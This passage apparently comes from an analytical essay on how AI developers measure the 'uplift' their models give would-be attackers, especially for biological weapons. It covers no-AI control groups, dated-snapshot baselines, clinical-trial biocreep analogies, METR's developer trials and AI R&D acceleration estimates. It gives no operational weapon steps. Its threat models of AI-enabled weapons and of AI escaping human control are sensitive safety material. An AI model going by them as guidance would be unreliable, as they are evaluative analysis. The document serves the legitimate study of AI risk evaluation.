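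After statistical adjustment, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a gain of 12 percentage points. The paper's headline is that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but 17% is only about 3.4 times 5%, and the interval given with the 4.16 figure (2.63 to 6.87) is for an odds ratio. Odds compare successes with failures, here 17 to 83 against 5 to 95, and when a tool helps, the odds ratio is always larger than the ratio of the success rates. Anyone who sets a threshold as a multiple has to specify which ratio they mean.

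On a test of practical virology knowledge, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, compared with 22% for specialists using the internet. The exception among the eight sets was a virology design task, on which the control group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. Everyone in that task received the key scientific paper at the start. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of the model's advantage, because finding the paper would have been a large part of the work. They also left out part of the instructions by mistake, which makes the result harder to interpret. If they are right about the paper, the measured uplift depends heavily on what the organizers give the control group.

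This trial has weaker protections than Active Site's. The ten people who alternated did so in a fixed order rather than a random one, and they produced a large share of the answers. Some participants had experience testing AI models, and a few found public test questions online.

The two trials do not contradict each other, because one measured whether people could find and apply knowledge, while the other measured whether they could also physically carry out a working experiment. How much weight a safety decision should give either trial depends on how much a lack of practical skill holds attackers back, and specialists disagree about that. Most of those Anthropic surveyed thought hands-on know-how was important, but some thought its importance as a barrier might be overstated.

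Evidence suggests that testing a model alone can either overstate or understate how much it helps novices. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, by 49% to 25% on one molecular biology test. The blog Planned Obsolescence describes the reverse. OpenAI reported in 2024 that GPT-4o raised novices' scores on long biology questions from 20–30% to 50–70%, yet GPT-4o alone apparently scored close to zero on them (possibly on a changed version of the test). A month later, OpenAI concluded that its next model, o1-preview, could not meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Its evidence about the model's laboratory skills came from three multiple-choice tests with no novices in them.

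Such substitutes were normal at the time. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025), part of a comparison of seven AI companies, listed a trial with human participants only for Anthropic.

### Adding an older model as a third group

A two-group trial gives one comparison. If the control group has no AI, the trial measures everything that AI adds, including what earlier models already gave people. If the control group has last year's model, it measures only the latest step. With three groups (no AI, an older model and the new model), a single trial gives both:

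total uplift = uplift from the older model + further uplift from the new one

Suppose 100 people in each group attempt the task, and 20 succeed with no AI, 30 with the older model and 35 with the new one.

| Comparison | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Older model against no AI | 10 points | −2 to +22 |
| New model against older model | 5 points | −8 to +18 |
| New model against no AI | 15 points | +3 to +27 |

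Only the last row shows a statistically significant gain. A developer that tested only the two groups with models would report no significant uplift, and so might the developer of the older model a year earlier. Adding the third group, which has no AI, requires another 100 participants but reveals a rise that both developers would have missed.

Comparing the new model with a control group from a previous trial might save money, but it is unreliable because participants, time limits and grading change between trials, and any of these can shift the scores by as much as a new model does. In Anthropic's trials, biologists writing a laboratory protocol made an average of 5.6 critical errors with Claude Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. The newer model may have been worse at this task, but the biologists using it also had three days to finish instead of four.

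Testers also have to decide whether people in the new-model group may use other models. Real attackers can, and both Active Site and Zhang and colleagues let participants switch between models from several companies. That design measures what AI as a whole adds. To measure what one release adds to existing models, testers need to give the older-model group every model already on the market, and the new-model group all of those plus the new one.

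### From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Mythos 5.1

A company can base a decision on an uplift figure only if it has said how much uplift is too much, and most companies have not. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that nearly all of the Forum's members had adopted the same threshold, which is whether a model significantly helps people with little expertise to obtain, make or use biological weapons. But their policies described the amount of help only as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", leaving the exact level to judgment.

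Anthropic set numerical thresholds for the trial it ran before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to its system card, the document that reports a model's test results, groups of 8 to 10 people spent up to two days drafting a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, a second group also had Claude Sonnet 4, and a third had the internet and Claude Opus 4. Both models ran without their usual safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic judged that risk would stay acceptable if a group with a model scored up to 2.8 times as high as the control group, and that a score 5 times as high would mean significant added risk.

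The average scores were 25% with the internet alone, 42% with Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4. Opus 4's uplift was therefore 2.53 times, or 38 points, and Sonnet 4 alone would have given 17 of those points. Every plan still contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below 2.8, but Anthropic decided it was too close to rule out dangerous capability. Outside experts had also found that the model substantially increased the risk in parts of the process, and it had done well on automated virology tasks. Anthropic released it under AI Safety Level 3, which has stricter protections against misuse and theft of the weights. Sonnet 4, at 1.70, was released under Anthropic's ordinary standard, Level 2. This is the clearest published case of a no-AI comparison informing a decision about safeguards. The caution was sensible because, with so few people and margins of 13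 points on both scores, the true ratio could easily have been above 2.8.

The upper threshold, however, was impossible to reach. The control group scored 25%, so even a perfect score would have been only 4 times as high. Any threshold stated as a multiple has this weakness, and it gets worse as the control group's score rises. A threshold in percentage points also has a ceiling, but the ceiling is easier to see.

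The research group Epoch AI argued in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (June 2025) that existing tests did not strongly show that language models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, largely because the tests could not provide much evidence either way. It still considered the Level 3 protections largely justified.

By April 2026 Anthropic was testing people with far more training. For Claude Mythos Preview, it asked biologists with doctorates to write a protocol for recovering a known virus, and counted how many of 18 possible critical failures each protocol contained. This was a true three-arm trial, with 6 people using only the internet, 10 using Claude Opus 4.6 and 12 using Mythos Preview. The Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6 failures and the Mythos Preview group 4.3. Anthropic describes the Mythos Preview group as better on average than the Opus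 4.6 group, but as "significantly" better only than the internet group, even though the internet group was the smallest. As in the invented example, the new model's total improvement over having no AI was easier to detect than its improvement over the previous model.

The threshold had also changed. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if people using the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, regardless of how the control group did. The no-AI group therefore helped readers interpret the result but did not affect whether the model passed. A fixed threshold has the advantage of not drifting, but it measures how good the protocols are rather than how much the model contributed to their quality.

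A second exercise in the same card had no control group. Ten biologists, all with Mythos Preview, tried to plan a catastrophic biological event. The result would have counted as notable if at least one plan was credible, owed a lot to the model, and was distinguishable from what earlier models had produced. The baseline for the last condition moves with each new model. Graders found the plans consistent with earlier generations, which is reassuring under this test, but the same would be true of every model in a series that improved slightly each time. Anthropic had recognized this problem a year earlier, when it compared Opus 4 with its predecessor on a set of creative biology questions and gave the result little weight because of a "frog-boiling effect".

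Control groups have since become less common in the company's reports. In June 2026, Anthropic compared seven chemists who had Claude Mythos 5 with three who had only the internet, and reported significant uplift. In the matching biology exercise, all five teams had the model. In an exercise on protecting crops from an engineered disease, teams needed 16 hours for work that graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. When Anthropic repeated the crop exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, seven of nine participants thought they could not have finished it without the model. None of the human tests described in that model's card included an internet-only group.

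Opinions about what people could have done without AI are a poor substitute for testing people without it. Over the eight weeks of Active Site's trial, the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while the group with AI became less convinced that it was helping.

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons has moved away from uplift too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the threshold used to cover AI that can "significantly help" an attacker and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may already give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. Because the new threshold compares a model with an expert, a control group of people without AI cannot establish whether the model meets it.

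### The ten releases with a no-AI baseline

In the earlier example, ten models each raise an attack's success rate by 0.5 percentage points, starting from 1% without AI. Suppose the rule now compares every model with people who have no AI and allows an increase of up to 2 points.

| Release | Success rate with the model | Increase over the model before | Increase over no AI | Result with a tolerance of 2 points |
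|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points | Passes |
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.5 points | 1.0 points | Passes |
| 3 | 2.5% | 0.5 points | 1.5 points | Passes |
| 4 | 3.0% | 0.5 points | 2.0 points | Passes |
| 5 | 3.5% | 0.5 points | 2.5 points | Refused |

The fourth model uses up the tolerance and the fifth is refused, although it adds no more risk than each earlier model did. The success rate stays at 3%, so 200 attempts a year lead to 6 successful attacks instead of 12. The limit on total risk is now R₀ + T instead of R₀ + n × T, however many models are released. Releasing a weaker version first no longer helps a developer, because the stronger version is still compared with people who have no AI.

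A model refused for exceeding the tolerance could still be approved later. Most of these trials use models with their safeguards removed, so they measure how much help an attacker could get if the safeguards failed. The developer could add protections and show that attackers can no longer get more than 2 points of help from the model. This is much harder for an open-weight model, since users can remove the protections.

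The limit holds only where attackers pick the most useful model and the others make no difference. It would not stop the ten models that each have a 1% chance of escaping human control, because each passes a 2-point test on its own.

An anchored rule is also easier to check, at least for models well inside the tolerance. A trial needs about 420 people per group to show that the first model's increase of 0.5 points is below 2 points, with the whole confidence interval under that limit. The moving rule, with its tolerance of 0.6 points, needed roughly 95,000. Increases close to the limit still require large trials. Showing that the fifth model's increase of 2.5 points exceeds 2 takes about 6,700 people per group, over 40 times as many as Active Site enrolled in total.

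With trials of the current size, whether a model passes can therefore depend on how the rule is written. Active Site's trial measured a change of −1.4 points, which is within a 2-point tolerance. The upper end of the interval, about +7 points, exceeds that tolerance. As a ratio, however, that upper end is 2.62, below the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable for Claude Opus 4.

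## Where a no-AI control group departs from real life

The ten-release example assumed a known success rate of 1% without AI. In practice, researchers have to measure that rate on people whose search engines, software and working habits now involve AI. Some of the resulting errors overstate how much a model helps, and others understate it. Understating the help is more dangerous in a release test because it can let a model pass when it should fail.

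### AI that gets into the control group

Search engines now answer many questions with a paragraph written by AI. If the control group can read these answers, it gets AI help, and the measured uplift will be too small. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that AI-written web pages cause the same problem. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), the control students used Google with its AI features switched off. The researchers accepted that this differed from the search engine students normally use.

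It is also hard to say what counts as AI. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies. One pointed out that programmers had autocomplete long before they had AI coding assistants, and that people stop calling some tools AI once they get used to them. Every control group has some technology, so an uplift figure means little unless the researchers say which tools the control group had.

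Participants can also use AI secretly. Another interviewee compared this with a drug trial, where people in the control group probably couldn't get hold of the drug if they tried. Anyone can open a chatbot at home. If a share c of the control group does so, and gains as much from it as the AI group does, then:

measured uplift = (1 − c) × true uplift

In the earlier trial, 20% of novices succeed with the internet alone and 35% succeed with a model. If 30% of the control group secretly uses the model, the group's success rate rises to 24.5% and the measured uplift falls from 15 percentage points to 10.5. The trial would then need about 300 people per group, instead of 140, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

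Known rates of cheating are much lower than that, at least in supervised trials. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 control participants admitted to occasional AI use, and excluding them did not change any conclusion. Rewarding success encourages volunteers to try as hard as a real attacker would, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat. Zhang and colleagues paid most of the people doing their written tasks by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers, but still could not rule out that some used AI elsewhere.

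### METR's developer experiments

The most detailed evidence about people who refuse to work without AI comes from software development. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that METR ran with 16 experienced developers. The developers listed real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with AI forbidden, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

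Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%.

Developers in METR's study mostly followed the no-AI condition. Reviewers who watched 54 screen recordings of AI-free tasks found forbidden AI use in only three, though developers were allowed to use search engines as normal, including any AI inside them. One developer, however, said afterward that they probably would not join another such study because they did not want to give up AI on half of their work.

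METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. By then many developers were using AI agents that could carry out whole tasks. METR (2026) gives these results:

| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment (16 people) | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
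| Second experiment, returning (10 people) | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second experiment, new (47 people) | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but considers these figures very weak evidence of how much. More developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand, saying, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed." Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to the no-AI condition.

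Random assignment can't correct for people and tasks that never enter the trial. Suppose all tasks take equally long without AI, and AI cuts that time by 60% on a quarter of them and by 10% on the rest. The true average saving is 22.5%. If developers keep every task with a 60% saving out of the trial, the trial will measure a saving of 10%, even if assignment is perfectly random. METR therefore believes its new estimates are probably lower bounds.

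METR had cut pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part, although METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason people stayed away. Timekeeping also got worse because developers often started on something else while an agent worked.

METR is considering several changes, each with drawbacks. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more developers to accept the no-AI condition. Giving developers fixed tasks would stop them from holding any back, but the tasks would no longer be a sample of their real work. Assigning each developer to one condition for the whole study would reduce the holding back of tasks, but even more developers might refuse to join.

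METR has also tried methods with no control group. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much more value they create with AI. According to O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck*, they reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, with the lowest figures coming from METR's own research staff. There is good reason to distrust such answers, since developers in the first experiment thought they were faster when they were slower. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated from the records of seven staff members that a coding agent made the tasks they used it for 1.5 to 13 times faster. METR treats this as a soft upper bound, partly because people choose to use agents on the tasks that suit them.

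METR's results show what can go wrong with a no-AI condition once people have come to depend on AI. They measure how fast programmers work, not how much AI would help anyone make a pathogen or break into a power grid. Part of the problem may not arise in biology trials, which set the tasks for everyone, whereas METR let developers choose their own. Participants in biology trials could still refuse to work without AI. Such people could not appear in the data from Hong and colleagues, who excluded anyone who would not accept random assignment, as trials normally do.

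### Faded skills and unrepresentative volunteers

Most of the errors described so far make uplift look too small, but fading skills make it look too large. Becker and colleagues point out that developers who rely on AI may get worse at working without it. A later trial could then find a large speedup mostly because developers had become slower without AI.

Suppose that 20% of novices could do a task in 2022 with the internet alone, and that AI now raises this to 35%. If people have since lost the habit of searching and reading for themselves, only 12% of a new control group might succeed. The trial would then measure an uplift of 23 points, although the success rate has risen only 15 points since 2022. The 23 points would show how far the success rate would fall if AI disappeared tomorrow.

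There is little evidence yet on how fast such skills fade. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* reports that students who used ChatGPT performed better but retained less. Failing to learn new material is different from losing an old skill, but the effect on a future control group could be similar.

People are also getting better at using AI. An AI company employee interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift for someone who had never used a chatbot, but thought that person might succeed at the same task after six months of practice. The same model can therefore produce more uplift in a later trial because its users have improved.

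Researchers also can't recruit terrorists, so their volunteers are students and professionals. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) assumes that most studies of this kind will rely on college students, who are likely to be highly motivated and already familiar with AI.

Testing students in place of real attackers biases the measured uplift, but the direction of the bias is unclear. Good students may manage well without AI, which leaves less room for a model to help. They may also ask better questions and notice more of a model's mistakes, which would increase the uplift. A real attacker might have years to work and a much stronger motive, or might be less capable than any of the volunteers. A larger sample of students would narrow the confidence interval but would not remove the bias.

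### What AI has changed, and what one model would change

Even without these errors, a no-AI control group shows only how much AI as a whole has changed what people can do, not what would change if a developer withheld one model.

The earlier trial, with success rates of 20% and 35%, would show the same 15-point difference whether or not a rival model was already on sale, because neither of its groups used one. If no other model helps with the task, withholding the new model keeps attackers at 20%, which is 15 points lower than if it were released. If an equally useful model is already on sale, attackers reach 35% either way, so withholding the new one doesn't lower their success rate.

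A control group that could use the rival model would reveal the difference. An AI answer at the top of a search page is part of the correct baseline for that group, but it would contaminate a no-AI group. Paskov and colleagues report that practitioners want clearer conventions for matching the control group to the decision the trial is meant to inform.

Safety decisions may also depend on how useful a model will be in a few years, when people have had more practice with it, and neither kind of control group can measure that.

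### Repairs

Researchers can limit AI in the control group's searches by switching off AI features, blocking known AI sites, or having the group use Google's "Web" tab, as Zhang and colleagues did. These measures remove AI summaries but not AI-written text on the pages themselves. A blocklist also misses any tool the researchers haven't heard of.

Hong and colleagues supervised participants on site, where they worked on Chromebooks that the study provided, with the two groups in separate spaces. Practitioners also suggest an "amnesty" after the study, when people can admit to using AI without penalty and researchers can exclude their results. But if the weakest members of the control group were the ones who cheated, excluding them raises the group's average and makes the uplift look smaller. Supervision is also expensive, and it stops when people go home. Tighter controls also make the trial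 less like months of ordinary use.

Researchers could keep the results of an old control group and compare later models with them. Of these repairs, only this one deals with fading skills, because the stored results come from people who did not yet rely on AI. It also spares new volunteers from working without AI. However, as with any fixed baseline, researchers would attribute to AI the gains from unrelated improvements, such as better instructional videos.

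Drug researchers have the same difficulty with old placebo groups. *The ABC of non-inferiority margin setting* describes "placebo creep", in which a drug's advantage over a placebo is smaller today than when researchers last measured it. Placebo results can also vary by place. Lev, Borovoi and colleagues (2026), in *A victim of its own progress*, cite an analysis of migraine trials in which patients on a placebo improved more in North America than elsewhere. Researchers who use a stored control group should therefore keep the trial's conditions unchanged and occasionally run a small new control group to check for drift.

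**Expert baselines.** Researchers can test whether novices with AI match specialists without it. This needs only one group of specialists, whose scores can serve for several models. But it doesn't measure uplift, meaning how much AI improves novices' performance, because novices might improve a great deal and still fall short of the specialists. The result also depends on how researchers test the specialists. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, specialists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues. More time might have raised the score that novices had to beat. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines used in AI evaluations and found shortcomings in the methods. As specialists adopt AI too, it will get harder to find some who still normally work without it.

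### Biocreep in clinical trials

When a disease already has an effective treatment, medical researchers often run a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new treatment is worse than the current one by more than a stated margin. Like the tolerance in a marginal risk test, the margin allows a small loss, in this case of effectiveness, in exchange for a treatment that is safer, cheaper or more convenient. If each new treatment only has to come within the margin of the last one approved, these losses can add up, which researchers call "biocreep".

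US and European guidance typically aims for a new drug to keep at least half of the older drug's effect. If three successive drugs each kept only half of their predecessor's effect, the third would have an eighth of the original drug's effect. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, raises this concern about stents and artificial valves that manufacturers test only against the previous generation. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, an observational study of registered and published trials, concludes that non-inferiority margins do not prevent treatment effects from declining on average.

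Contaminated groups make biocreep more likely. In *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, Mo, Lim and colleagues (2020) simulated four trials in a row. Treatments A, B, C and D were 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original standard of care, and each was compared with the one before it. When every patient kept to the assigned treatment, A had only a 2% chance of acceptance. When 30% of the patients in each group switched to the other group's treatment, even D had a 7% chance of becoming the new standard.

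Switching does this because it makes the two groups more alike. If 30% switch in each direction, the difference between the groups shrinks to 40% of its true size (70% minus 30%), so a real loss of 10 points looks like 4. D is accepted only if all four inferior treatments pass. A 7% chance of that means each had roughly an even chance of passing its own trial, since 0.51 to the fourth power is about 0.07. Even 10% switching raises the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior treatment in a single trial from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%.

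The same thing can happen when a developer compares a new model with an older one. If people in the older-model group secretly use the new model, its added risk looks smaller than it is. The new model can then pass even if it adds more risk than the tolerance, and total risk can rise faster than the rule appears to allow.

A placebo group guards against biocreep because it gets the same inactive treatment in every trial, however many drugs regulators have approved since. If D has lost most of the original benefit, it will barely beat the placebo, even if it looks about as good as C. Where a placebo group is impossible, Lev and colleagues recommend basing the margin at least partly on the older drug's own placebo trials, which are a form of stored control group.

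A placebo group also shows whether a trial can detect a difference. A badly run non-inferiority trial tends to make two treatments look alike, so the new one passes. *Through the looking glass* explains that the European regulator suggests including a placebo group wherever possible for this reason. A comparison of two AI models has the same weakness. If the tasks are so hard that almost everyone fails, the new model will appear to add nothing. A no-AI group helps expose this problem, because people using an older model that is known to be useful should outperform it. If they don't, the trial was probably too insensitive to clear the new model.

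In medicine, the obstacle is that patients on a placebo go without treatment. International guidance generally allows placebos when no proven treatment exists or when patients risk only brief discomfort. It can also allow them when the science requires a placebo and it adds no risk of serious or irreversible harm, or when patients could not otherwise get the treatment and the research serves local needs. Giving a placebo instead of a treatment known to save lives is usually unacceptable. Lev and colleagues argue that most trials of drugs to prevent migraine no longer meet these conditions, because effective drugs exist and a placebo can mean 12 to 24 weeks of avoidable attacks. They prefer designs with a short placebo period, early exit for patients who get worse, and access to other medication.

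This objection is much weaker for uplift trials. A volunteer who does laboratory exercises without a chatbot for eight weeks loses some convenience but no medical care. However, participants always know whether they have a chatbot, while a patient on a placebo usually doesn't know it. Participants without a chatbot may give up sooner, which would inflate the measured uplift. People may also decline to take part, as METR found.

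## Comparing a model with the tools of a fixed date

For example, an assessor who uses a dated snapshot from the end of 2023 compares a new model with GPT-4 and the web as it was then, no matter how many better models have come out since.

### Reference dates in company policies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) uses a snapshot in its "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI measures a model's help to novices "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". If a model reaches High, OpenAI requires strong safeguards against misuse before releasing it.

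OpenAI also uses 2021 in its test for which dangers to track. A danger has to be "net new", meaning that people could not cause the same harm at the same scale and cost without frontier AI, using existing tools such as those of 2021. That year is close to a no-AI baseline because ChatGPT came out in late 2022, although GPT-3 was already on sale in 2021 and Google DeepMind released the code of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, that July.

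OpenAI's baseline for AI self-improvement is 2024. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to what those researchers could do in 2024. The baseline therefore includes the AI tools they already used that year. OpenAI's top level, "Critical", includes a model that makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. The cybersecurity thresholds have no baseline date and describe what a model can do, such as automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target.

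Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025 version) uses 2023 as its reference date. It compares what attackers with a basic scientific education could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve with "2023-level online resources". It assumes the attackers have funding and up to a year, but no specialized expertise at the start. In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum also described Anthropic as using a fixed 2023 baseline when it assesses risk before safeguards.

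Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that the comparison is "hard to make in practice". It says it wants to measure risk relative to the world in 2023 to see how much risk the current generations of models are creating. In the trial of Claude Opus 4 that same month, the control group had the internet but no AI model, which only approximates the world of 2023.

By July 2026, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had moved the reference to 2023 from the threshold for known weapons to a footnote on the threshold for novel weapons. The threshold for known weapons still concerns models that can significantly help people with basic technical training, but it no longer states a baseline. The threshold for novel weapons covers a model that lets a well-funded team do work for which it would otherwise have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists. Anthropic gives a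 world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of what "otherwise" means.

The new footnote explicitly includes models such as GPT-4 in the baseline, which the old wording, "online resources", left unclear. But the footnote is only an example. For known weapons, readers can no longer tell from the threshold itself whether "significantly help" means compared with 2023, with no AI, or with last month's models.

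### The ten releases with a snapshot

Suppose an assessor in the ten-release example takes a snapshot after the second release, when the attack's success rate is 2.0%, and allows an increase of up to 2 percentage points over that rate.

| Release | Success rate with the model | Increase over the model before | Increase over the snapshot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points | Passes |
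| 4 | 3.0% | 0.5 points | 1.0 points | Passes |
| 5 | 3.5% | 0.5 points | 1.5 points | Passes |
| 6 | 4.0% | 0.5 points | 2.0 points | Passes |
| 7 | 4.5% | 0.5 points | 2.5 points | Refused |

The success rate stays at 4%, so 200 attempts a year lead to 8 successful attacks. The number stayed at 6 under the no-AI rule with the same tolerance, which blocked the fifth model, and reached 12 under the moving baseline. Total risk can rise no higher than Rₛ + T, where Rₛ is the risk on the snapshot date and T is the tolerance.

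Choosing a date therefore means choosing how much of the existing risk from AI to accept without question. Each release before the snapshot raises the ceiling by 0.5 points. A company that sets its own date has a reason to choose a late one. A 2023 date allows more risk than a 2021 date by whatever amount the first popular chatbots added.

### Building a snapshot

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists the tools in its baseline, so anyone running the comparison would have to draw up the list. A year is too vague a date for that list. In January 2023, the best chatbot open to the public ran on GPT-3.5. By December, people could use GPT-4, and Meta had published the weights of Llama 2. OpenAI also updated GPT-4 more than once that year under the same name. A usable list must give a specific day, the exact version of each model, and whether the models' refusals are switched on.

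Someone then has to keep the old models running. A closed model is available only while its developer hosts it, and developers regularly retire old ones. Anthropic retired Claude 2 in July 2025. That November it promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, which makes later tests possible, but only with Anthropic's cooperation. Open-weight models are easier to keep available, since anyone with a copy of Llama 2 can still run it. But a 2023 snapshot of only open models would leave out GPT-4, the strongest public model of that year, so the baseline would be too low and the new model's contribution would look too large.

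The web is harder to preserve than a model. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library, keeps dated copies of many pages, but not the order in which a search engine would have listed them, and its coverage of videos and paywalled papers is patchy. Filtering today's search results by date does not recreate an old search, because the ranking is today's and authors edit old pages. Building a search tool on a stored copy of the web would be more faithful. Common Crawl, another nonprofit, has published such copies for years. The tool would be expensive to build, but developers could share it. A copy from 2021 would also contain very little text written by chatbots, a form of contamination that researchers can't keep out of a live no-AI control group.

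Volunteers remember what they have learned since the reference year, and a programmer who refuses to work without AI agents might be just as unwilling to go back to a chatbot from 2023. Stored results from a large trial run in the reference year would avoid this problem. It is too late to run one for 2021 or 2023, but a developer could still do it for a future date.

Much of what a model can do depends on its scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools, keep notes and work through a long task. A 2023 model with 2026 scaffolding may do things that nobody could get from it in 2023. Under the March 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company treats a model as notably more capable and assesses it again in full once six months of better fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding have accumulated.

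The effect could be large. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic informally estimated that each year of improvements made after a model's initial training was worth a threefold increase in computing power. If a 2023 model got the full benefit, three years of improvements would be worth a 27-fold increase (3 × 3 × 3). The model would probably benefit much less, because developers design new scaffolding for new models.

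If the snapshot includes software released after its date, it gets stronger every year and becomes a slow-moving baseline. Excluding that software means the assessor attributes to the new model some help that attackers could already get from an old one. Freezing the software is the better choice for an anchor, because otherwise someone could fine-tune a 2023 open-weight model on the answers of a 2026 model, giving the "2023 model" many of the newer model's abilities. An assessor who freezes the software can still run a second comparison with current scaffolding to see how much of the measured increase comes from the scaffolding.

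Choosing a date for the tools leaves open how much people can spend on them and how well they use them. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) when it came out, which made long automated tasks expensive. OpenAI avoids the question of price by assuming "unlimited access", and Anthropic's 2025 wording does so by giving the attackers funding. Neither definition specifies how good the attackers are at using AI. A volunteer who has used chatbots for three years will get more out of GPT-4 than most people did in 2023, which raises the snapshot group's score and makes the new model look less dangerous.

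The assessor also has to choose between the defenses of the reference year and those of today. If companies that sell synthetic DNA now screen orders more carefully, some attacks that would have worked in 2023 will fail with either set of tools. For a release decision, it makes sense to use today's defenses on both sides of the comparison, since an attacker would face those.

### A fixed period as the baseline for speed

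A dated snapshot can record how fast models were improving as well as how capable they were. If AI starts doing AI research, models may improve faster than companies can make them safe, so an assessor needs a past rate of improvement to compare with the current one.

A moving baseline would hide this kind of acceleration too. Suppose progress gets 20% faster every year. Each annual comparison shows a rise of 20%, well below a threshold set at a doubling. But after four years, the pace has doubled compared with the starting year (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07).

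METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used a fixed period, March 2024 to October 2025, as its baseline. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had during the baseline period.

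This estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the reference period, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

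Outsiders can't check much of this. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

The estimate also depends on the reference period. METR notes that the true acceleration could be lower if the historical rate was unusually slow. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI ability started rising faster around 2024, when developers released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In a post written after METR's report, nostalgebraist argues that this speedup happened at OpenAI first and reached Anthropic only in late 2025 (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024).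 If so, METR's reference period includes months when Anthropic had not yet benefited from a technique that had already sped up OpenAI, and the doubling is partly a result of that delay.

The 1.4 figure for all developers is consistent with this argument, but METR says it could also arise because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are among the redacted material, so readers can't tell from the public evidence which explanation is right.

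Some reports of the finding use a different baseline. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes Anthropic as developing AI about twice as fast as "a year ago". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) compares the year to October 2026 with the previous twelve months, rather than with the nineteen months METR used (March 2024 to October 2025). The difference matters little in 2026. But if Anthropic kept up its doubled pace, a comparison in late 2027 with "a year ago" would show no acceleration, while a comparison with METR's baseline would still show a doubling.

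Fixing the comparison period does not help if the unit of measurement changes. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, points out that this does not mean they did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Kwa still concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers produce, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. That assumption fails if AI writes longer code for the same job.

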